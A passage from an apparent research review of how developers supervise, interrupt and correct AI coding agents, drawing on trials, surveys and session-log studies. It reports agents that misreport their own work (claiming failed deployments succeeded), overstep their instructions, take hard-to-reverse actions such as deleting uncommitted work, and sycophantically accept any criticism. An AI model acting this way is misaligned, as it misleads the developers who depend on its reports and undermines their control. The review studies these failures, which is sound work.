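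The interviews suggest why greater awareness didn't lead to more successful interventions. A dashboard can show that an agent is waiting, but a developer still has to read the agent's work to tell whether it is building infinite scroll instead of numbered pages. The dashboard may even make such mistakes harder to spot. Some participants said that checking each session themselves had reminded them what every agent was doing. With the dashboard, one described "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and another was less likely to ask follow-up questions or look closely.

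The experiment tested the whole tool, and participants watched a short video about supervising agents before using it, so we can't attribute the gains to the dashboard alone. Participants also didn't have to review or merge the code, and Long and colleagues made only a light check that each change was there. Completing more changes in 20 minutes is an advantage, but some of those changes may have needed correcting later.

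### Trials of access to AI

The best-known experiment on AI and programming provides less evidence about supervision than people sometimes assume. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

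Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time on tasks where AI was allowed.

The METR experiment shows that correcting the AI of early 2025 took developers noticeable time. It doesn't show whether they checked too much or too little, because METR varied only their access to AI and let them decide how closely to supervise it. If they had accepted more suggestions without changes, they might have finished sooner but produced worse code.

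The slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, although both estimates are compatible with a small slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

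METR considers the new trial only very weak evidence of the speedup's size. Developers often worked on something else while they waited for agents, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Any future trial of supervision would have the same difficulty, because checking an agent often means briefly interrupting other work.

In a more recent survey, published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these estimates may be too high. Around March 2025, the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

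### The missing experiment

A search found no 2026 experiments that randomly assigned when or how often developers reviewed a coding agent's work. The closest match is still the test of intermediate and final checks by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, but it used simulated agents and tasks that did not involve programming.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is one of several newer projects that vary something related to checking between steps. It compares approving every action, having a model decide which actions need approval, and setting rules in advance. These approaches change how often people have to step in, but the paper is about whether an agent oversteps its authority, and its example is booking a ride to the airport rather than an engineering task.

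*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares how well 14 programmers understand the result when they use Claude Code and when they use an assistant organised around design decisions. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, but lets people in the combined condition use the AI as they like. The most relevant tool may be *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that uses a developer's edits and rejections to learn how often to ask for input. Its designers have yet to run the controlled study they propose.

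A suitable trial would give developers the same agent and similar tasks, then randomly assign them to review the work after the plan, after each part or only at the end. It could test whether working incrementally causes the higher success rate that Kumar and colleagues observed (83% against 38%), or whether developers choose to work that way in cases that are more likely to succeed anyway.

Such a trial would have to be large to detect a modest effect on quality. The chain model predicts that spaced checks would raise quality from 74% to 80%, and researchers would need more than 700 independent tasks for each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of significance. The same model predicts over 40% less work for the agent, so a much smaller trial could test whether early checks save rework, even if it couldn't show whether they make the finished code better.

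## Watching and asking developers

Nobody has run that trial yet, so the best evidence on how developers correct agents in real projects comes from watching them work and asking them about it. These studies show what developers do and what reasons they give, but they can't show that a way of working caused a good result, because the developers chose how to work.

### How developers corrected an early agent

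In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 19 Microsoft employees each spent about an hour with Cursor's agent, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They thought aloud while working on open issues in projects they had contributed to. Only three had used Cursor before. The researchers asked them to make only small changes by hand and use the AI for everything else, because some people in a pilot had abandoned the agent once they started editing code themselves.

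The developers sent 269 prompts about 33 issues. They dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real, and solved 16 of the other 29. "Solved" means the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, though in six cases some configuration or testing was left for later.

The developers supervised the agent closely. They followed it live for 84% of prompts and read the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code. But they stopped the agent early in only 11% of prompts. They stopped it 39% of the time when a response contained more than three actions, such as edits or commands, and 9% of the time otherwise.

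Some of this restraint came from not knowing what an interruption would do. One developer could see that the agent was on the wrong track but waited for it to finish, saying "I am scared it will break something". Another could tell that the tests were failing from how long they were taking. The developer worked on the issue by hand without telling the agent, leaving it to detect the failures itself.

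Most corrections came after the agent had finished a turn. Of the prompts that asked for code changes, 52% asked the agent to refine something it had already written, and developers rarely went back to a saved state. Developers included expert knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts for new code and 65% of prompts for refinements, so some of that knowledge reached the agent only after it had built something without it. Such delays wasted work in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues. They are partly unavoidable, since a developer may not think to mention a convention until the agent breaks it.

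The agent also did things nobody had asked for. It changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't requested any changes. One developer was pleased that it had anticipated their wishes. Another was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests, which deleted the log.

### What went with success

The table shows how often developers solved an issue when they did or didn't do each of five things. The counts for refinements were calculated from percentages in the paper.

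| | Solved when they did | Solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Worked incrementally (otherwise one-shot) | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Wrote or edited code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Asked for refinements | 13 of 19 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The first row is the best-known result, but the paper reports it only as percentages, which aren't enough to work out the counts. Elsewhere, the paper divides the 33 issues into 18 that developers tackled incrementally and 15 others. The percentages can't refer to that division, because 83% of 18 plus 38% of 15 is about 21 successes, and there were only 16.

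With at most 16 successes in total, a rate of 83% must mean 5 of 6, 10 of 12 or 15 of 18. The last would leave only one success for the one-shot group, and one success cannot give a rate of 38%. So the 83% comes from either 6 or 12 issues. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.15, depending on the exact counts. That range is too favourable, because the test treats the issues as independent and some developers worked on more than one.

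The same test on the other rows gives p = 0.03 for writing code by hand and p = 0.19 for expert knowledge. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests themselves and warn against generalising from such a small sample.

Studying more issues wouldn't settle what caused the successes. In 10 of the 14 issues where developers wrote code by hand, they only edited the agent's suggestions. People are more likely to tidy up code that is nearly right, so hand editing may just show that the agent was already close. The same could be true of refinements, since there is little point in refining a hopeless attempt. The type of issue mattered too. Developers solved all five bugs that affected only the user interface, where one look shows whether the fix worked, but only 5 of the 13 other bugs. The paper doesn't say how these bugs were divided between the two strategies.

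The table shows no benefit from testing by hand, but developers probably tested most when they had reason to think something was wrong, which would hide any benefit.

The measure of success is also the developer's own judgement, and nobody checked the changes independently. Someone who approved a change part by part may be more satisfied with it than someone who received a large, unfamiliar diff, even if the code is equally good.

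The title of the study's conference version, *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, claims more than the design can support. The agent never worked on these issues alone, so we don't know how many it would have solved without help. Today's agents would certainly solve more of them in one attempt than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which leaves less room for incremental work to improve the result. Still, the direction of the finding is plausible and fits the developers' comments that large changes are hard to repair.

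### Agents that accept any criticism

A developer's correction can be wrong, and the agent in this study did little to guard against that because it tended to agree with whatever the developer had just said. One developer complained, "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change". This agreeableness made developers trust the agent less, especially when it explained a bug one way and then contradicted itself after they objected.

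This makes false alarms more harmful. In the chain model, one in five false alarms added a fault to sound work, though that figure was invented. The share will be higher if the agent accepts every mistaken objection. Agreement from such an agent also gives the developer no evidence that the objection was right.

One developer got around the problem by asking the agent questions instead of giving it instructions, for example whether a change might have negative consequences. The agent then had to assess the change itself. The developer solved the issue and also learned that the code contained some unnecessary type checks. This is only one case, but the technique takes almost no effort. In the pagination example, the developer could ask "How does a visitor get to page 7?" before telling the agent that it has built the wrong thing.

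Kumar and colleagues didn't count how often the agent gave way, and newer models may resist more. But in the 2026 PAUSE experiment, bad plans from a weak model still made an agent fail more often on tasks it had previously solved.

### How professionals keep control

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All 13 controlled the design, the code or both. Of the 11 who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

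The developers also gave the agent little to do at a time. The typical developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never handed over more than six at once. Another described a whole feature for scoring annotations, listed the steps, and told the agent to do only the first. This prompt gives the agent the full goal from the start while keeping each change small enough to check. It may avoid some of the losses that Laban and colleagues found when models received their instructions in pieces.

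The developers checked different things depending on what they knew. Nine were working in their own field and had the agent write code, and all nine reviewed every change. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and let the agent lead the coding. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and what the program did. For instance, two of them refused to let it install extra packages. This seems a sensible way to use limited knowledge, since someone who can't judge thirty lines of server code can still see that a page has no numbered links.

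In the survey, 23 people described agents as unsuitable for producing finished code in one go, without changes or checks, and five described them as suitable. For carrying out a well-defined plan, 28 called agents suitable and two called them unsuitable. These are counts of remarks in written answers, and on each question, most of the 99 respondents expressed no view. The survey dates from 2025, and some respondents had already noticed that newer models could handle larger tasks.

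The study shows that close control was common among these professionals, but it did not measure whether this improved their software. The observed developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The title also can't be applied to all professionals, because the researchers found nearly all of the 13 observed developers through their own contacts, and only 6% of the people they invited to the survey responded.

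A year later, some experienced developers were watching less of the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise an agent. The developers distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting for it, and moved between the two during a single run. One watched YouTube while waiting. Another would read the agent's output for a while, do something else, then come back and stop the agent if something looked badly off.

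Checking the finished work was still important for people who planned carefully. One developer said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that they saw the agent's guesses only when they reviewed the work. The ambiguous pagination plan has the same problem.

Park and colleagues also read 102 Reddit threads about coding agents and found developers making repeated corrections permanent. Some added them to a file of instructions that the agent reads each time. Others wrote small programs that run automatically, because an agent may neglect written instructions as a conversation grows. One such program ran the most relevant test after every edit, so that the agent would learn about a failure "before it stacks three more edits on a broken base". This checks the work between steps without needing the developer's attention, but it only catches faults that a test can detect.

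*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that people who found the agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### Why developers step in

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About half of the respondents worked as software developers or engineers, about half used agents every day, and 64% lived in the United States. The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions they received, often because someone had finished implausibly fast. The sample therefore helps show what concerns people who use agents, but it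 doesn't represent developers in general.

Most respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. These were some of their reasons:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
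| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons all concern whether the agent is doing the right work, and an approval prompt for a single action reveals little about that. The figures show how many people gave each reason, not how often they intervened for it. Someone who corrects misunderstandings every day and stopped one dangerous command last month counts once in each row. The session logs in the next section better show how often people interrupt.

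In the same survey, 65% of developers said the agent should pause and check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions were ambiguous. Only about a third had stepped in over a risky command, but it makes sense to want a pause before an action that rarely goes wrong if the damage would be severe when it did.

A pause before a risky command is also easier to provide than a pause for ambiguous instructions, because a program can recognise, for example, that a command will change a live database. An agent that takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll may not notice that the instruction was ambiguous. Respondents who had stepped in over misunderstandings were more likely to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66%, against 40% of the others), but such a pause may depend on the agent noticing the kind of ambiguity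 it missed when it misunderstood them.

How much autonomy people gave the agent depended more on the person than on the activity. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate the agent's autonomy in 11 activities, including planning, testing and documentation. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2%. The other 70% came from other sources, including differences in which activities each person gave the agent more autonomy for.

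Comparisons in observational studies are harder to interpret if close supervision is partly a personal habit, because developers who supervise closely may also differ in other ways that affect the result, such as how clearly they write their requests. Adjusting for the type of work would do little to correct for those differences.

Careful code review also didn't carry over to approving the agent's actions. Of the respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. Among the others it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than people who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how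 long and how often people had used agents.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since many actions are familiar and harmless, but the survey can't distinguish them from careless ones. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a developer who reads every diff also pays attention to the approval prompts.

### The cost of waiting and being interrupted

To catch a misunderstanding while the agent is working, a developer has to watch it, often for a minute or two at a time. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped it after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's log hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven said they turned to their phones or social media.

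Developers get little rest when they leave an agent running, because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions that the user's request left open and suggests other things to consider. The user can discuss them there without changing the work in progress.

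In an experiment, 16 people used an agent with and without Sidecar to build small web tools or make short videos. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, the median rating for how scattered their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

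With Sidecar, six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised from the list that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was making until they saw the finished screen. A short list of decisions may therefore make an early check easier than a log or a diff does. But nobody scored the finished work, so the experiment doesn't show that catching these decisions early improved it.

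The experiment also adds to the sparse evidence that people discover new things they want partway through. One participant was making a restaurant advert with dogs as the characters. The participant rejected Sidecar's ideas about the dogs' personalities as beside the point, but got the idea of ending on the restaurant's logo from reading them. Not everyone wanted to see every decision, though. One designer had no interest in the choice of algorithm and would rather have known where the agent got its fonts and spacing.

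Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. Before testing ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this, usually with about three sessions at once. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra effort. The signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until someone happened to look. Getting agents to ask more questions will help less if the developer is busy with two other agents. One interviewee found that when sessions worked on overlapping code, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

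Supervising agents can be tiring even when using them saves work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other things were more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

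Part of the burden may come from doing two jobs at once. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how people read and understand code, found that AI assistance increased participants' workload regardless of the size of the code or their experience. The paper attributes this to participants having to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding, while still having to understand the code. The task was reading code, so the result may not apply to a developer who leaves an agent to write it.

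Interruptions take up developers' time even after the check is over. The position paper *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. It also cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. Developers interrupt themselves in this way when they turn from other work to check on an agent.

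We can add this recovery time to C in the formula for spacing checks, √(C × M). With a two-minute check and one mistake an hour, the best interval was about 11 minutes. If the developer also needs ten minutes to recover from each check, C rises from 2 to 12 and the best interval becomes about 27 minutes. That is nearly half the average time between mistakes, so the approximation is rough, but a developer who is deep in other work should clearly check less often than one who is waiting for the agent anyway. Checking during a natural break avoids the recovery time altogether.

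## Logs of real coding sessions

Session logs show how often people correct the agents they use for their own work, but they leave out whatever a developer read, thought or did outside the session. Like the observational studies, they also can't show that a way of working caused a good result.

### Who wrote which line

The SWE-chat logs come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits, and who published the records with their code. Baumann and colleagues released the second version in September 2026, with almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. Many pages still quote the April version, which was about a third of the size. Users kept 44.3% of the agents' code in the April data and 59.4% in the September data. Between the two versions, the number of projects more than tripled and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell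 from 85% to 69%, so we can't tell how much of the rise reflects better agents.

While a session runs, Entire saves copies of the code on a separate branch of the project. When the developer commits, Entire uses these copies to count how many of the committed lines came from the agent and how many from the person. To find out what happened to the rest of the agent's code, Baumann and colleagues replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compare the file with its previous version and tag the new lines as the agent's, then look for the tagged lines in the commit. They also checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand. In 92 cases the code was gone, and in the other eight the commit contained something similar.

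This method identifies who typed a line, but someone else may have decided what the line should do. If a developer sends three messages explaining how numbered pages work and the agent rewrites everything to match, all of the code counts as the agent's. If the developer instead sends no messages and fixes one line of a 50-line change by hand, 2% of the code counts as human.

Baumann and colleagues use these shares to sort sessions into three modes. A session is human-only if the agent wrote none of the committed code (25.0% of sessions), collaborative if it wrote some but less than 99% (33.9%), and vibe coding if it wrote at least 99% (41.1%). The developer with three messages was therefore vibe coding and the one with the single edit was collaborating, although the first corrected the agent far more.

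### Vibe coding and collaborative coding

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code kept in the commit | n/a | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Possible vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Possible vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |

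Vibe coding introduced about three times as many possible vulnerabilities per line as collaborative coding and cost about three times as much. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive, since the collaborative sessions were the cheapest.

This comparison provides little evidence about course correction, because people corrected the agent in both modes. They pushed back after roughly 46% of turns in each mode and typed more per committed line when vibe coding. The modes differ in whether the person also wrote some of the code.

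The cost figures also favour collaboration because they divide the price of the agent's tokens by all committed lines, including those the person wrote, and exclude the cost of the person's labour. This is why human-only sessions can have a cost of $1.33 per 100 lines even though the agent wrote none of those lines.

We can roughly correct for this. Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code on average. They wrote nearly all of it in vibe coding sessions and none in human-only ones, so if that average is over sessions, they wrote about 42% of the code in collaborative sessions. Dividing $0.92 by 0.42 gives about $2.20 per 100 lines of agent-written code, which is much closer to $2.71. The calculation mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from counting the person's lines.

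The vulnerability rates may have a similar problem. The rate across all sessions was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure weights every line equally, vibe coding supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, even though it made up 41% of sessions. The other modes must then include some very large changes. If those changes were, for example, copied libraries or generated files, they would add thousands of lines with few findings and make the other modes look safer than they were.

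Two of the scanner's rules also produced almost half of the findings, one about outside code in build scripts (33%) and one about how JavaScript programs put file paths together (13%). New projects need build scripts, so if people vibe code more often in new projects, that alone would raise the rate.

The sessions differ in other ways too. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, so the vibe-coded sessions are later on average and probably used newer models at different prices. About 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own project, which may have influenced the vibe-coding figures even more, at least at first. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) limited the April data to fully agent-written Claude Code sessions and applied a few other filters. About 31% of the remaining sessions came from Entire's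 project.

Baumann and colleagues still find the cost gap after adjusting for the type of request and project, but they don't adjust the vulnerability rates. People may well let more insecure code through when they write none of it themselves, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of silent faults. However, we can't tell from the logs how much of the threefold difference this explains.

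### What half of all turns means

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

A language model labelled the messages, and it was instructed to count changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as corrections. It therefore doesn't follow that agents get half of their work wrong. The model was also fairly small, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched the human labels in 79 of 100 test cases.

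Pushback was highest, at 74% each, for visible interfaces and a version-control topic that came mostly from Entire's own project. Interfaces may be harder for agents, or people may notice the mistakes more easily.

Much of the steering in real sessions looks like ordinary development. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified almost 75,000 messages that developers sent to AI assistants in their code editors. Only 5.9% asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.2% redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted, and 2.7% confirmed that something had worked.

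Some corrections probably supply facts that would have helped from the start. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic requests, analysed 718 opening messages from SWE-chat that asked for new code or a bug fix. In 64% of them, the developer stated only the problem. Only 5% of the bug-fix requests described what the software should do instead. With that description added to a bare statement of the bug, two DeepSeek models fixed about 8 percentage points more of the bugs.

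*RealSWE* started with 1,589 messages and kept the 718 that users had written themselves. Of those removed, 523 were plans that Claude Code had produced. A session that opens with a finished plan can look like one-shot generation, even if the developer spent an hour arguing about the plan beforehand, so the logs may not show some of the corrections that were easiest to make.

Logs of real coding sessions certainly omit some failures. SWE-chat has no record of a session if the developer abandoned everything the agent did, because nothing was committed. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection that doesn't depend on developers opting in, criticises SWE-chat for this bias towards success. The average session in SWE-chat scored 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were missing and should have scored zero, the true average would be 65.9, and if 30% were missing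 it would be 51.2. The missing sessions probably include many in which the developer tried to correct the agent and gave up.

### Seven kinds of breakdown

Tang and colleagues looked for the breakdowns behind developers' objections in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat's April version, so the two studies aren't independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding assistants as files in the project.

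GPT-5.4 read whole sessions and listed each breakdown with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of the breakdowns because the evidence didn't support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and considered 93% genuine. An episode can belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
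| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built infinite scroll instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than it was asked | 10.2% | Changed code in response to a question |
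| Ran commands wrongly | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

Faulty code is the fourth most common kind of breakdown. Better programming ability wouldn't necessarily prevent the three more common kinds, and tests often wouldn't reveal them.

Breakdowns were much rarer than pushback. In command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, there were about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback after 46 of every 100 turns. The definitions differ, since an argument that runs over several messages counts as one breakdown and a change of mind shouldn't count at all. The size of the gap still suggests that most pushback is routine steering.

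Most breakdowns did little lasting harm. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. The agent caused damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, for example by publishing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. The developers were there to object in all of these sessions, so the figures don't show how much damage unsupervised agents would do.

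### Who fixed the problem

Only 9.33% of the episodes showed a resolution in the conversation. Of those, 91.49% were resolved by the agent after the developer explicitly corrected it, 5.5% by the developer taking over, and 3.0% by the agent correcting itself.

The study counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to it at some point. If an agent sees a failing test and repairs the code before the developer says anything, the study normally has no episode to count. The 91.49% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers found the episodes, and these figures don't establish that most mistakes stay unfixed or that agents almost never repair their own.

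The 9.33% is low partly because people rarely say that a fix has worked. They move on to the next request or close the session, so Tang and colleagues label the other episodes "unknown" instead of "unresolved".

Agents corrected themselves in about 20% of resolved cases where they had run a command wrongly, compared with 3% for all kinds of breakdown. Agents seem to fix mistakes more easily when an error message reveals them.

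Breakdowns also tended to recur. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Some projects are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if agents remembered every correction. But we'd also expect the pattern if corrections are lost between sessions, so it supports writing repeated corrections into an instruction file.

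Breakdowns per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but failures to follow instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. False reports are a particular problem for supervision because a developer who reads that the tests have passed has less reason to check.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code users in general, most of whom had not volunteered their logs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

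Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to watch for trouble and step in.

But the study compares different people at different levels of experience. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. Anthropic also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that didn't suit them. That default has since changed for most subscribers, so the trend may look different now.

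Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common ones:

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
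| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval for an action | 11% |

Only about a third of interruptions were clearly corrections of the work. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are catching more mistakes.

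Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain both changes, so the figures aren't evidence that stepping in less often would have improved the results.

### How often agents ask

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks get more complex, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, however, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. They describe this difference from Anthropic's results as surprising.

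The two studies may be counting different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to a tool that shows the user a question with options. If the 3% counts only such calls, it leaves out questions the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had a model read the context and decide why Claude had stopped, which would include both kinds of question.

Complexity also matters, because an average over all turns includes many requests, such as "commit this", that need no clarifying question. In SWE-chat, agents asked clarifying questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Users also interrupted more when they wanted code written, so accounting for complexity reduces the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

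Neither study measured whether the agent asked at the right moment. An agent could ask which shade of grey to use for the page links and never ask whether the user wanted links at all. Anthropic points out that some of the questions may come from features such as plan mode, and those would be weak evidence that the model recognised its own uncertainty.

### Expertise and recovery from trouble

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change).

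Choosing between numbered pages and infinite scroll is a planning decision, which users normally make. But Claude makes about 30% of planning decisions. If it rarely asks first, users may discover some of those choices only when they see the result.

A model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, which is different from programming skill. For example, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script.

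| | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" means the transcript contains evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing, or a frustrated user. The rate of verified success after trouble was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

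In these logs, the rates of recovery from trouble come closest to measuring the value of a good correction. They fit the PAUSE experiment, in which telling an agent to reconsider hardly helped but telling it what to do often did. Someone who understands the task can explain what is wrong and what would be right, while a novice may only be able to say that the code still doesn't work.

Experts achieved this without stepping in after every small action. Each expert prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Clear instructions probably let Claude get further before it needs help.

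However, a model judged both success and expertise from the same transcript, basing the expertise rating partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Users may look more expert when a session is going well, and good corrections raise their rating by definition. So the study can't separate knowledge of the subject from skill at steering.

The strict measure of success may also understate how often novices succeed. A success counted as verified only if the model found evidence such as a commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Someone who has never used version control can get what they wanted without leaving such evidence. This might be why novices did only half as well on verified success but came much closer on partial success. Verified success differed little by occupation, at 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and 26% for everyone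 else.

### Training models on corrections

A user's correction normally helps only in the current session. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn users' follow-up messages into training data so that the model might avoid the same mistake with other people.

Their method uses the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it reads the user's reply. They show the model the original conversation together with the reply, and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer. The score for a token is

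log (probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

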